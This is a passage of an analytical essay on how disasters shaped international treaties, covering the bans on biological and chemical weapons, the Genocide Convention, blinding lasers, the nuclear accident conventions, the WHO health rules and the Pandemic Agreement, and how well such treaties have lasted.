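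Britain and the United States had built germ weapons programmes of their own during the Second World War. CBW Events, a research chronology, records that in February 1952 British advisers asked for an assurance that their country would use germ weapons only in retaliation, and that Winston Churchill, then prime minister, mocked the request. In 1969 Britain proposed a ban on the weapons. It had suffered no biological attack since 1952, but it had acquired nuclear weapons and stopped developing germ weapons.

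The accident most often linked to the convention involved a chemical weapon rather than a biological one. In March 1968 an aircraft on a test flight at Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, sprayed the nerve agent VX, and some of it drifted over nearby ranches. About 6,000 sheep died or fell ill. The accident and the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam drew the attention of Congress and the press to the army's chemical and biological programmes. President Nixon's administration reviewed both programmes together in 1969.

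On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and said that the United States would destroy its stocks whatever other countries did. He kept the chemical weapons, including the agent that had poisoned the sheep, and promised only not to use them first. The sheep accident helped end the American biological programme, even though it involved a chemical weapon.

Britain had already submitted a draft convention in Geneva in July 1969. Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*, part of the official record of the British Parliament, contains the announcement made that day by Fred Mulley, the minister who submitted it. The draft was meant to strengthen the Geneva Protocol by banning the production and possession of biological weapons as well as their use. Under the draft, a state that believed it was under biological attack could complain to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate.

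The Soviet Union and its allies, and many non-aligned states, at first refused to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross's overview, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, credits Nixon's decision with helping to change their position. His decision also affected the scope of the ban. In February 1970 he renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Hansard's *Biological Weapons Toxins* (1970) records that by the end of April Britain had told the Geneva committee that the British draft should specifically cover them too.

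The agreed text grew out of a Soviet redraft of March 1971. According to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1971), it covered much the same ground as the British draft. The main difference was that it lacked the express ban on use and the complaints procedure through the Secretary-General. Britain resisted these omissions. Headlines listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* show that it refused to sponsor the American–Soviet draft of August 1971 and, within a week, joined Canada in proposing changes. But the finished convention sends complaints to the Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto. The General Assembly approved it by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, according to Tuzmukhamedov, a Russian professor of international law.

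The Soviet government had resisted a role for the Secretary-General before. In the 1966 space talks, its delegate rejected a Japanese proposal that states should report risky experiments to him in advance, arguing that he should have no part in how states applied the treaty. But in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, in which Iraq used poison gas, the UN set up a procedure for investigating the use of chemical and biological weapons. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) notes that the procedure's legal basis was the 1925 protocol, not the 1972 convention.

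### How useful the weapons seemed

Many people say the ban was possible because generals thought biological weapons were of little use. Germs take days to work, depend on the weather and may infect the side that released them. Nixon spoke of their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A country with nuclear weapons also didn't need biological ones to deter an attack.

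The best evidence for this view comes from chemical weapons. The same governments discussed chemical and biological weapons in the same committee, after the same accident in Utah. Western governments insisted on verification for a chemical ban, and states did not conclude one until 1993. Western governments accepted a biological ban without inspectors, even though a germ laboratory is at least as easy to hide as a chemical plant. If difficulty of verification had been the obstacle, it should have blocked both bans. Armies stocked nerve gas because they expected it to work on a battlefield, and few expected germs to.

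Biological weapons had low military value for the United States but potentially a great deal for other countries, which gave the United States a good reason to want a ban. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect people across very large areas, so failure was not the reason the government gave the weapons up. Some of Nixon's advisers worried that a cheap weapon able to kill whole populations would help poorer countries catch up with nuclear powers.

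Low value also cannot explain why the Soviet Union signed, because it secretly expanded its own programme afterwards. It more likely signed because nobody could check whether it complied, so the treaty hardly constrained it. The treaty may therefore have lacked inspections both because Western governments did not care enough about the weapons to insist on inspections and because the Soviet government would not have accepted them.

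### Lemkin, the Holocaust and the crime of genocide

The idea behind the Genocide Convention is older than the Holocaust. In 1933 Raphael Lemkin, a Polish Jewish lawyer, proposed that international law should punish attempts to destroy ethnic, religious and social groups. He was thinking partly of the massacres of Armenians during the First World War. A conference of lawyers received his paper but did not act on it. After Germany invaded Poland in 1939, Lemkin fled and reached the United States, where he coined the word "genocide" in a 1944 book. Most of his family died in the Holocaust.

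Lemkin's career fits Kingdon's account of how a ready proposal waits for a problem that will bring it attention. The final push came in October 1946, when the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the leading Nazis, counted persecution as a crime against humanity only where it was connected with the war. Most of what the Nazis had done to German Jews before September 1939 therefore went unpunished. With Lemkin's encouragement, Cuba, India and Panama took the subject to the General Assembly, which that December adopted Resolution 96(I), declaring genocide a crime under international law. The resolution compared genocide to homicide, defining it as "a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups" (quoted in Facing History & Ourselves, *Negotiating the Convention on the Punishment and Prevention of the Crime*). The convention closed the gap the judges had left by stating that genocide is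 a crime in peace as well as in war.

The UN Secretariat wrote the first draft in 1947. According to the reference publisher Salem Press, Lemkin contributed to it together with Vespasian Pella, a Romanian lawyer, and Henri Donnedieu de Vabres, a French one who had been a judge at Nuremberg. The draft was much broader than the treaty that came out of it. It protected political groups and also linguistic ones, and it divided genocide into three types:

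- **Physical genocide** meant killing a group's members or keeping them in conditions likely to kill them.
- **Biological genocide** meant preventing births, for example by sterilisation.
- **Cultural genocide** meant destroying what made the group distinct, for example by banning its language, burning its books or taking away its children.

A committee of seven states revised this draft in 1948, and the General Assembly's legal committee then went through it line by line in Paris that autumn. According to the United Nations record of an early meeting, Venezuela's delegate said the main points in dispute were cultural genocide, an international criminal court and the protection of political groups. States later cut or weakened all three.

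### What states took out of the Genocide Convention

Resolution 96(I) had named political groups among the past victims of genocide, and at first 29 states on the legal committee voted to protect them in the convention. Opponents argued that this would hamper governments in dealing with subversive movements at home. According to the United Nations record, Uruguay's delegate said he had voted to drop the word "deliberate" from the definition only because his government did not want political groups protected. He presumably meant that a government fighting rebels would want the definition to be as narrow as possible if it covered them.

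Weeks later the committee reversed itself and excluded political groups by 22 votes to 6, with 12 abstentions. The United States, which had been the main supporter of including them, asked for the change because it feared that many states would otherwise reject the convention. According to the United Nations record, the American delegate, Ernest Gross, complained that his government had given way to obtain unanimous approval, and that the Soviet Union and others had then surprised it by abstaining in a committee vote.

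Several Latin American governments, as well as the Soviet Union, wanted political groups left out. People often blame the Soviet Union alone for this deletion, but the Soviet bloc was far too small to carry the votes. There was also a principled argument for the deletion, as Lemkin himself thought political groups lacked the permanence of nations and religions. He was willing to drop them to save the treaty.

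The two blocs changed sides on cultural genocide. The communist states of Eastern Europe strongly supported the clause, and Western and settler states, including Canada and Australia, voted it down. Opponents reasonably objected that closing libraries did not belong in the same treaty as mass murder. Canada and Australia also had policies of assimilating indigenous peoples that the clause could have covered. One part of the clause, on the forcible transfer of children, survived after Greece proposed restoring it. Greece was fighting a civil war and had accused communist guerrillas of taking thousands of children abroad that year, so this provision may have been a reaction to current events as much as to the Nazi past.

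The Secretariat draft provided for an international court and would also have let any country try a suspect it caught. States removed the second provision and reduced the first to a reference to a court that might exist one day. The Soviet Union in particular regarded an international criminal court as an interference with sovereignty.

The core of the definition of genocide came from the Holocaust. The clause on deadly living conditions describes the ghettos and camps, and the clause on preventing births describes Nazi sterilisation. The Nazis had also killed communists and social democrats for their politics, closed Polish universities and looted libraries, but states deleted the clauses that covered those acts. Governments' interests largely explain which clauses survived. The facts of the Holocaust cannot, because the deleted clauses described the same disaster.

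The memory of the Holocaust also made it embarrassing to fail to agree on a treaty. The United Nations' *Sixty-Sixth Meeting* (1948) records the French delegate, Charles Chaumont, warning that going back on the decision to have a convention would disappoint the peoples of the world. Few governments wanted to be seen voting against a ban on genocide. This pressure secured a treaty but weakened it, because supporters who needed everyone's agreement had to give up whatever an important group of states would not accept.

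### Which choices came from events

The four tests of timing give a different result for each treaty.

| Test | Outer Space Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Genocide Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the harm occurred? | No attack from orbit, but a test had damaged satellites | Yes, in China | Yes |
| Did negotiators know of it? | Yes, of the damaged satellites | In part; the West dismissed much of the evidence | Yes |
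| Did they accept its cause? | Yes | Not in public | Yes |
| Did it put the treaty on the agenda? | No; the coming Moon landings did | No; chemical weapons and a British proposal did | Mostly, though Lemkin's proposal came earlier |

Only the Genocide Convention counts as "after" on every test, with a reservation about the last. The Biological Weapons Convention counts as "before" mainly because its negotiators paid no attention to a disaster that had already happened, the killings by Unit 731. A researcher who coded treaties by date, using an independent list of mass killings, would put the convention in the "after" group and attribute to the killings effects that they do not seem to have had.

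The clauses traceable to events mostly define what is forbidden and when the prohibition applies. They include the list of acts that count as genocide, the rule that genocide is a crime in peacetime, and perhaps the duty to consult about risky experiments in space. Nixon's decision on toxins is an example of a powerful state's interests shaping a treaty, but it widened the treaty, so those interests did not always weaken the text.

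Powerful states had the most influence on clauses that would have let outsiders examine or judge their conduct. Early proposals included inspection of satellites, investigation by the Secretary-General and trial by an international court, but none survived intact. The Soviet Union opposed all three. The United States wanted to protect its spy satellites, and it accepted the loss of the investigation procedure when it and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts in August 1971. Soviet reasons are harder to establish than American ones because the evidence is mainly what Soviet diplomats told other governments. But the Soviet Union took the same position in 1948, three years after an undisputed disaster, as it did in 1966 and 1971.

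## Subjects regulated both before and after a disaster

States made rules on poison gas, nuclear accidents and epidemics both before and after a disaster, so these subjects test the effect of timing better than the four treaties do. If the later rules on gas are stronger than the earlier ones, the nature of gas cannot be the reason, because it did not change.

Between the earlier and later treaties, lawyers and scientists also learned from previous drafts, states founded new organisations, and the great powers became friendlier or more hostile. Suppose a gas treaty from 1925 has no inspections and one from 1993 does, and gas killed thousands of people in the 1980s. The deaths may have persuaded governments to accept inspectors, or governments may have begun to accept them on every subject. One way to tell is to look at a subject that had no disaster in the same years. If treaties on that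 subject also added inspections, the deaths were probably not the main reason. A short gap between disaster and treaty also helps, because fewer other things can change in five months than in seven decades.

### The gas ban of 1899

In 1899 delegates from 26 governments met at The Hague, at Russia's invitation, to discuss arms limits and the laws of war. One of the declarations they produced, published by the ICRC as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, bound the parties not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. It applied only in wars between parties, and it stopped applying as soon as a non-party joined either side. A party could withdraw with a year's notice. The declaration had no provisions for checking compliance or penalizing violations.

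No army had a usable gas shell at the time. *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, a history by American delegation member Frederick Holls, reports that the American naval officer Alfred Mahan gave this as a reason to vote against the ban. Mahan argued that nobody could yet know whether gas would be more or less merciful than existing weapons. He also thought it illogical to worry about choking men with gas while allowing torpedoes to drown hundreds of sailors at night. The United States cast the only vote against. Britain made its agreement depend on a unanimous vote and joined in 1907.

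Delegates were less willing to give up weapons they expected to use. Nine states voted for a proposal to ban automatic rifles, six voted against it and six abstained. Russia was the only great power to support it. Russia also wanted a general ban on new weapons based on electricity or chemistry, but the conference put the question aside. Bunk's *The International Chemical Weapons Taboo* argues that the gas ban passed because governments were not yet giving up anything important.

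In discussing bullets, William Crozier, another American delegate, pointed out a weakness in this way of writing rules. The conference's proposed ban on bullets that expanded in the body described how they were made. Crozier said a designer could obey the rule and still make a bullet that turned end over end inside the wound. He warned of the "danger in attempting to cover a principle by the specification of details".

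### What happened at Ypres

On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. Because they fired no projectile, the attack fell outside the wording of the Hague declaration on asphyxiating gases. In the House of Commons, a member asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, a war minister, conceded that the text covered only projectiles, but said its purpose was obviously to stop armies from spreading gas by any means (Hansard, 1915). lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* notes that a separate, older rule prohibited the use of poison in war.

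The official *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas*, issued in June 1915, accused the French of using gas first, a public defence that did not depend on the loophole. It quoted a French memo on irritant grenades and cartridges. The French had used tear gas since August 1914, with little effect, and Germany had fired shells filled with irritants that October.

Better wording would probably not have saved the ban. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, an encyclopedia article, reports that Britain copied the cylinder method in September 1915, but that artillery and mortars delivered most of the gas in the war. The declaration covered shells, though an army could argue that a shell containing some explosive had more than one purpose. The declaration lapsed by its own terms in April 1917, when the United States entered the war without being a party, but by then both sides had been using gas for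 two years.

### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

The First World War didn't convince everyone that gas was worse than other weapons. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes how supporters of gas used casualty figures to present it as humane. Britain counted 180,983 gassed soldiers, of whom 6,062 (3.3 per cent) died. Bullets and shrapnel killed a much larger share of the men they hit. Opponents replied that gas clouds had also harmed civilians and that aircraft would soon be able to drop gas on cities.

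The victors of the First World War quickly forbade Germany, in the Treaty of Versailles, to make, import or possess chemical weapons. They were much more cautious about restricting themselves. At a conference in Washington in 1922, a committee of experts from five powers concluded that states could forbid gas attacks on cities but not on enemy soldiers. The American delegation overruled its own experts, and the five powers agreed to ban all use of gas. Their treaty never came into force because France objected to its rules on submarines.

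The Geneva Protocol came out of a conference on the arms trade. On 7 May 1925 the American delegate proposed to ban exports of poison gas. Countries without a large chemical industry objected that they would be defenceless against countries that had one. Delegates also struggled to separate war gases from chemicals that factories needed. By early June they had given up on an export ban and settled for a ban on use, which they could copy from the Washington treaty. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* reports that the conference's legal committee could not agree whether international law already forbade gas.

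Poland asked the conference to add germ weapons to the ban on gas. Gas had just caused a disaster, but a League of Nations committee had reported in 1924 that nobody had used bacteria as a weapon in the war, and its experts doubted that they would be much use. The treaty nevertheless banned both kinds of weapon in the same sentence and on the same terms. This is about as close as the history of treaties comes to an experiment on whether timing changes the rule, and in this case it did not.

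The protocol improved on 1899 mainly in scope, because the gas attacks of the First World War had led states to close the gap that the attackers had used. It covers gases "and all analogous liquids, materials or devices" (NTI, *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, 1925), so an army could no longer escape the ban by using cylinders. It also stays in force between its parties when an outsider joins the war, and it has no withdrawal clause. But it still allows states to make and store gas, and it has no verification, enforcement or adjustment procedure. The United States, which had started the discussion, did not ratify it until 1975.

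### Iraq and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, and against its own Kurdish population, during the war of 1980–1988. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. The protocol did not restrict production, so Iraq could build its stocks without violating it. Iraq bought many of the ingredients from foreign companies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states signed in January 1993, is stronger than the protocol on nearly every feature. It bans developing, making, keeping and using chemical weapons "never under any circumstances", which removes the right to retaliate in kind. Its basic rule depends on purpose, like that of the Biological Weapons Convention, so any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a state has it for a permitted purpose and in a suitable quantity. But the negotiators added three lists, called schedules, which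 determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit:

- **Schedule 1** contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection.
- **Schedule 2** contains chemicals with some commercial uses, such as an ingredient of mustard gas that also goes into inks. Plants that handle more than set amounts must declare them and may receive inspectors.
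- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, one of the main gases of the First World War. A government must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit if it makes more than 200.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government must declare a plant that makes 100 tonnes of phosgene a year, but the plant is not subject to routine inspection. Another party that suspects the plant of supplying a weapons programme can demand a challenge inspection. The inspected country cannot veto the inspection, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop it.

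The lists of chemicals, called schedules, make the Chemical Weapons Convention more precise than the Biological Weapons Convention, and the rule based on purpose still covers unlisted chemicals. The parties can also change the schedules without a formal amendment. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, a year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. Parties may not sell chemicals in the first two schedules to states outside the convention. A party can withdraw on terms close to those of the Biological Weapons Convention, by giving 90 days' notice and stating its reasons.

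The Iran-Iraq War does not explain all of this. Talks on a chemical ban were under way before it began, because the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had promised to continue them. The idea of banning chemicals by purpose goes back to a draft from the disarmament conference of 1932–1934, according to The Trench. The United States announced in January 1984 that it would propose a treaty with strict verification, about two months before UN experts confirmed that gas had been used against Iranian troops. The Soviet Union accepted compulsory challenge inspections only in 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev.

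Missile treaties are a useful comparison because no nuclear war had taken place. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed to inspections in their December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and again in START I in 1991. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) searched a database of 128 arms control agreements and counted 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They did the work during a two-day research event, and they inferred from the dates that rivals trusted each other just when each was very vulnerable, but the cluster itself is hard to dismiss. Inspections arrived on several subjects at once, with and without a disaster, so the end of the Cold War explains the chemical inspectors better than Iraq does.

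The war probably had more influence on the parts of the convention that deal with industry and trade. Western governments began coordinating export controls on chemicals in 1985, after finding that Iraq was using their companies' products. Governments had considered trade controls in 1925 and dropped them, but accepted them after seeing Iraq build an arsenal from commercial supplies.

### Why the ban on blinding lasers held

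A ban adopted before anyone has used a weapon can succeed, unlike the 1899 ban. In October 1995 states banned laser weapons made to blind people, and there are no confirmed reports of an army using one in battle since.

*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck 1996) recounts that Sweden and Switzerland first raised the issue of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck worked in the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which led the campaign. Most governments regarded the weapons as science fiction. Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC held four meetings of experts to study whether the weapons were feasible, what injuries they would cause and whether existing law covered them. Some officials asked whether blinding a soldier was not better than killing him, which resembles Mahan's argument about gas.

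Indifference to blinding lasers ended when working weapons appeared. In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese company, offered a portable laser at an arms fair and claimed in a leaflet that it could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The American army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defence in July.

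The United States was the only country to oppose a ban on blinding laser weapons outright at the last preparatory meeting in January. Its delegate said that the problems for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. On 1 September the Pentagon began supporting a ban on lasers designed to blind permanently, but insisted on its right to use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. Six weeks later the conference adopted a protocol on those terms.

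Four things might explain why this ban has lasted, and they are not equally convincing.

One difference is the wording. The 1899 declaration covered shells whose "sole object" was to spread gas. The laser ban, in FAS's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so a manufacturer cannot escape it by adding a second purpose. But it has loopholes too, since it allows lasers that attack optical equipment and excuses blindness that lawful lasers cause by accident.

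Governments also knew more about lasers, because they could read about the injuries in the ICRC's reports and see the weapons in sales leaflets, whereas the delegates of 1899 had no gas shell to examine. The delay helped in this respect, because negotiators could distinguish the lasers they wanted from the ones they did not.

The more important reason is probably that armies gave up little under the ban. They kept the lasers that guide bombs and measure range, and a soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him. Chlorine, by contrast, offered a way to break the stalemate in the trenches, at least at first. Once one side had used gas, the other had a strong reason to do the same.

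Finally, the ban has not been tested in a comparable war. No war since 1995 has involved the great powers fighting each other directly for years, as they did from 1914 to 1918. By 1913 the gas declaration had also gone 14 years without a violation.

According to SIPRI, a Swedish arms research institute, the same conference failed to finish its other main task, tightening the rules on landmines. Mines had already killed and maimed large numbers of people and were injuring civilians every day, while the weapon that governments did agree on had blinded nobody. Armies already owned millions of mines and had plans that relied on them.

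### Reactor accidents from Three Mile Island to Fukushima

Before 1986, the international rules on reactor safety were voluntary, including the safety standards published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy.

About 140,000 people left the area after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The accident also caused alarm far beyond the United States, and several foreign governments sent observers or asked for the American reports. But very little radioactive material escaped, and the failures concerned training and supervision, which American regulators could correct themselves. The IAEA reviewed its voluntary standards and, in 1982, began sending teams of experts to inspect plants at the host country's invitation. In 1984 and 1985 it also published non-binding guidelines on what governments should tell each other about an accident and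 how they could help.

After Chernobyl, states adopted treaties on the subject of those guidelines. Government experts met at the IAEA on 21 July 1986 and had two drafts by 15 August, and states adopted both on 26 September. The Option Space attributes the speed to the IAEA, which already had lawyers, technical experts and the Soviet Union as a member. Prior work also helped, as Kingdon's theory would suggest.

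The **notification convention** applies when an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed a border, or may do so, and could affect safety in another country. The government that had the accident must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must follow up with details such as the amount released and the weather. The convention sets no radiation level above which accidents must be reported, so that government makes the first judgement. The convention doesn't require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

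The **assistance convention** requires less of countries. A country that needs help may ask for it, and the country it asks must quickly say whether it can help, but does not have to help. Much of the convention deals with practical matters such as who directs the foreign teams, who pays and whether the helpers have legal immunity.

Both treaties cover what happens after a reactor has failed, and neither sets rules for running one safely. The drafters could hardly have set such rules, because they finished ten days before the Soviet Union gave its full account of the accident on 25 August. They could write a duty to warn neighbours without knowing why the reactor had exploded. They were responding most directly to the Soviet government's initial silence.

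Governments did not adopt a treaty on nuclear safety itself until the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land and binds governments to have an independent regulator, review the safety of old plants and prepare for emergencies. Most of its articles require only "appropriate steps", much like the vague "appropriate measures" of the ozone convention. Every three years each party writes a report and the others question it at a meeting, but there are no inspections or penalties. Chernobyl was still an influence eight years later, because Western governments were worried about other Soviet-built reactors in countries that had recently left the Soviet bloc.

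The Fukushima accident led only to a voluntary action plan, partly because the duties to warn and help already existed, which left less for a new treaty to do. But there was still a gap in the law. Switzerland proposed amending the 1994 convention to require countries to bring old reactors closer to modern standards. At a conference in February 2015, the parties could not agree on the amendment and issued a non-binding declaration instead. Filling the gap meant expensive work on many reactors, including American and Russian ones, whereas telling a neighbour about an accident costs almost nothing. The radioactive material from Fukushima also fell mostly on Japan and the Pacific, so fewer governments had an angry public to satisfy.

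### Epidemics from 1969 to the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted its International Health Regulations in 1969. They required governments to report the first cases of certain diseases within 24 hours and limited the measures that countries could take against travellers and goods. From 1981 the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003, and the regulations did not require it to, because SARS was not on the list. The gas declaration had similarly failed to cover chlorine released from cylinders.

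The 2005 revision replaced the list with a test for whether an event may be an international health emergency. An event passes if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, and it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event passes. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia that has killed several people would qualify because it is both serious and unusual, even if nobody had identified the virus. Governments must always report a few diseases, including SARS, without applying the test.

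WHO also gained the right to use unofficial sources, such as news reports, and to ask a government to confirm the information. That is a mild form of verification, though WHO inspectors still cannot enter a country without its consent. WHO can issue recommendations during an emergency, but governments need not follow them, and the regulations have no penalties. Member states can still amend the regulations by a vote that binds every member except those that object in time.

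This revision was already under way when SARS sped it up. WHO's members had asked for new regulations in 1995, after outbreaks of cholera, plague and Ebola, but the work had progressed slowly for years. The World Health Assembly adopted the new text two years after SARS.

COVID-19 killed many times more people than SARS, but the international rules that followed took longer to agree and were more contested. States amended the health regulations in 2024, adding a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. On 20 May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It covers much more than the regulations, including preventing diseases from passing from animals to people, research, and supplies of vaccines and drugs. But it leaves governments wide discretion and denies WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. Once the agreement has been in force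 for a party for two years, that party may withdraw with a year's notice.

States left the hardest question to an annex, which they must adopt before the agreement can open for signature. The annex is to set up a system in which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the resulting products. Under the agreement itself, participating manufacturers are to offer WHO about 20 per cent of their output of vaccines, tests and treatments in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

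The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that in September they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover, which laboratories and sequence databases could take part, and whom an advisory group should report to. They had not settled whether to leave out influenza viruses. Some delegations saw no reason to hurry. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the agreement's architects had warned about the effects of delay. In November Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Another round ended on 13 November with the annex still unfinished. The new target is the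 health assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Young's theory that a shock helps least when it divides states can account for this delay. During COVID-19, poorer countries learned that they might share a virus and then wait for the vaccine while rich countries bought the first supplies. Countries with large drug companies learned that others would ask them for a fixed share of production. The unfinished part of the agreement covers the issues on which these interests conflict.

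### Which features changed

The table compares each set of rules with the one before it. The nuclear column covers the two conventions of 1986, which came after voluntary guidelines.

| Feature | Gas, 1899 to 1925 | Gas, 1925 to 1993 | Nuclear accidents, 1985 to 1986 | Epidemics, 1969 to 2005 | Epidemics, 2005 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Wider: any device, and germs | Wider: making and keeping too | Little change, but now binding | Wider: any dangerous outbreak | Wider: prevention and supplies |
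| Precision | Lower: a general ban replaces a narrow one | Higher: lists and tonnages | Little change | Lower: a test replaces a list | Lower: mostly general duties |
| Verification | None in either | Much stronger: declarations and inspectors | None in either | Slightly stronger: unofficial reports | Little change |
| Enforcement | None in either | Stronger: loss of rights, trade limits | Slightly stronger: arbitration or a court, with an opt-out | No penalties in either | No penalties in either |
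| Adjustment | None in either | Stronger: quick changes to lists | Amendments bind those who accept | No change | Amendments bind those who accept |
| Exit | Notice clause disappears | 90 days' notice, with reasons | A year's notice | No change | A year's notice, after two years |

Scope grew more regularly after a disaster than any other treaty feature, usually to cover what the old rules had missed. States responded to the release of gas from cylinders at Ypres by banning the use of poison gas by any device, to SARS by requiring reports of unlisted diseases, and to Soviet silence about Chernobyl by making warnings of nuclear accidents compulsory.

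Precision fell in three of the five cases and rose clearly in only one, the opposite of what one would expect from the Montreal Protocol. A short list is precise, but that precision left SARS and the chlorine cylinders uncovered, and drafters who had seen this chose broader language. The Chemical Weapons Convention achieved both breadth and precision by combining a broad ban with exact lists, but its negotiators had more than twenty years and a large body of earlier drafts to work from.

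Verification improved greatly only once, and missile treaties gained inspectors in the same years without any disaster. The First World War, Chernobyl and COVID-19 were among the worst disasters of their kind, but none led states to accept inspectors on the subject concerned. These cases give little support to the popular belief that fear makes governments accept inspection.

The pattern of harder withdrawal terms after a disaster disappears when the treaties compared cover the same subject. This weakens an earlier result, because the harder terms of the Genocide Convention and the Montreal Protocol were the best evidence among the four treaties that a disaster makes states accept longer commitments. The 1899 gas declaration required a year's notice, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days and a statement of reasons. The nuclear conventions and the Pandemic Agreement allow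 a party to leave on a year's notice, as does the Outer Space Treaty.

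## How the treaties have lasted and whether they were obeyed

No state seems to have withdrawn from any of the four treaties so far, even though a party can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice and the Biological Weapons Convention on three months'. But states may stay in a treaty and secretly break it, or obey it long after the main danger has moved to something it does not cover. How well a treaty lasts therefore depends on whether it keeps its parties, whether they obey it and whether they keep it up to date.

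### Keeping parties

The figure for the Biological Weapons Convention comes from UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), and the others are for 2025.

| Treaty | Parties | States outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 198, including the European Union | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 189 | Eight, among them Egypt, Israel and Syria |
| Genocide Convention | 153 | About forty, among them Indonesia and Japan |
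| Outer Space Treaty | About 118 | Mostly states without rockets of their own; Iran has signed but not ratified |

Comoros and Kiribati joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 2025, bringing it from 187 parties to 189 according to CBW Events (2025), though SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives the total as 190. Cost is very unlikely to be keeping the other eight states out, since UNODA estimates that Chad would pay $64 towards the convention's costs and Israel, the largest contributor among them, $11,922. The ranking of the treaties does not follow whether they were drafted before or after a disaster, since the two pre-disaster treaties come second and last.

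The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines shows that a treaty can lose parties even if it is precise and follows great harm. When states negotiated it, mines were killing or injuring roughly 20,000 people a year, most of them civilians. The convention forbids parties to use, make or keep the mines, and gives them four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. More than 160 states had joined by 2025. That summer Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. They all border Russia, which never joined and has mined Ukraine extensively.

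Finland joined the mine ban treaty only in 2012, after a long argument in which its army wanted to keep the mines, and then destroyed about a million of them. Nzelibe's theory that unopposed treaties are the fragile ones would suggest that a commitment made over such opposition should have lasted, but Finland withdrew. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

Under the exit clause, a party can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The five countries at peace could therefore leave, but Ukraine could not while it was fighting. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead, which the text does not allow for.

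Statistics on how long agreements survive exist mainly for the United States. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* covers 7,966 American agreements that appeared in an official list between 1982 and 2012. American law has two main ways to make a binding agreement. A "treaty" needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, while an "executive agreement" needs a simple majority in both houses, which Congress often gives in advance, or no vote at all. Only 5 per cent of the agreements were treaties in this sense.

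Nyarko used survival analysis, a method from medicine that estimates the risk that something will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. A typical agreement made in 1982 had a 15 per cent chance of ending by 2012 if it was a treaty and a 50 per cent chance if it was an executive agreement. The gap remained after Nyarko controlled for subject, partner country, president and the balance of parties in Congress. It was slightly wider when the president had little support in the Senate, with a treaty's risk of ending at about 27 per cent of an executive agreement's, against 31 per cent when support was stronger. That fits the idea that a commitment is more serious if it is hard to get approved, but the difference is small and Nyarko calls the test preliminary.

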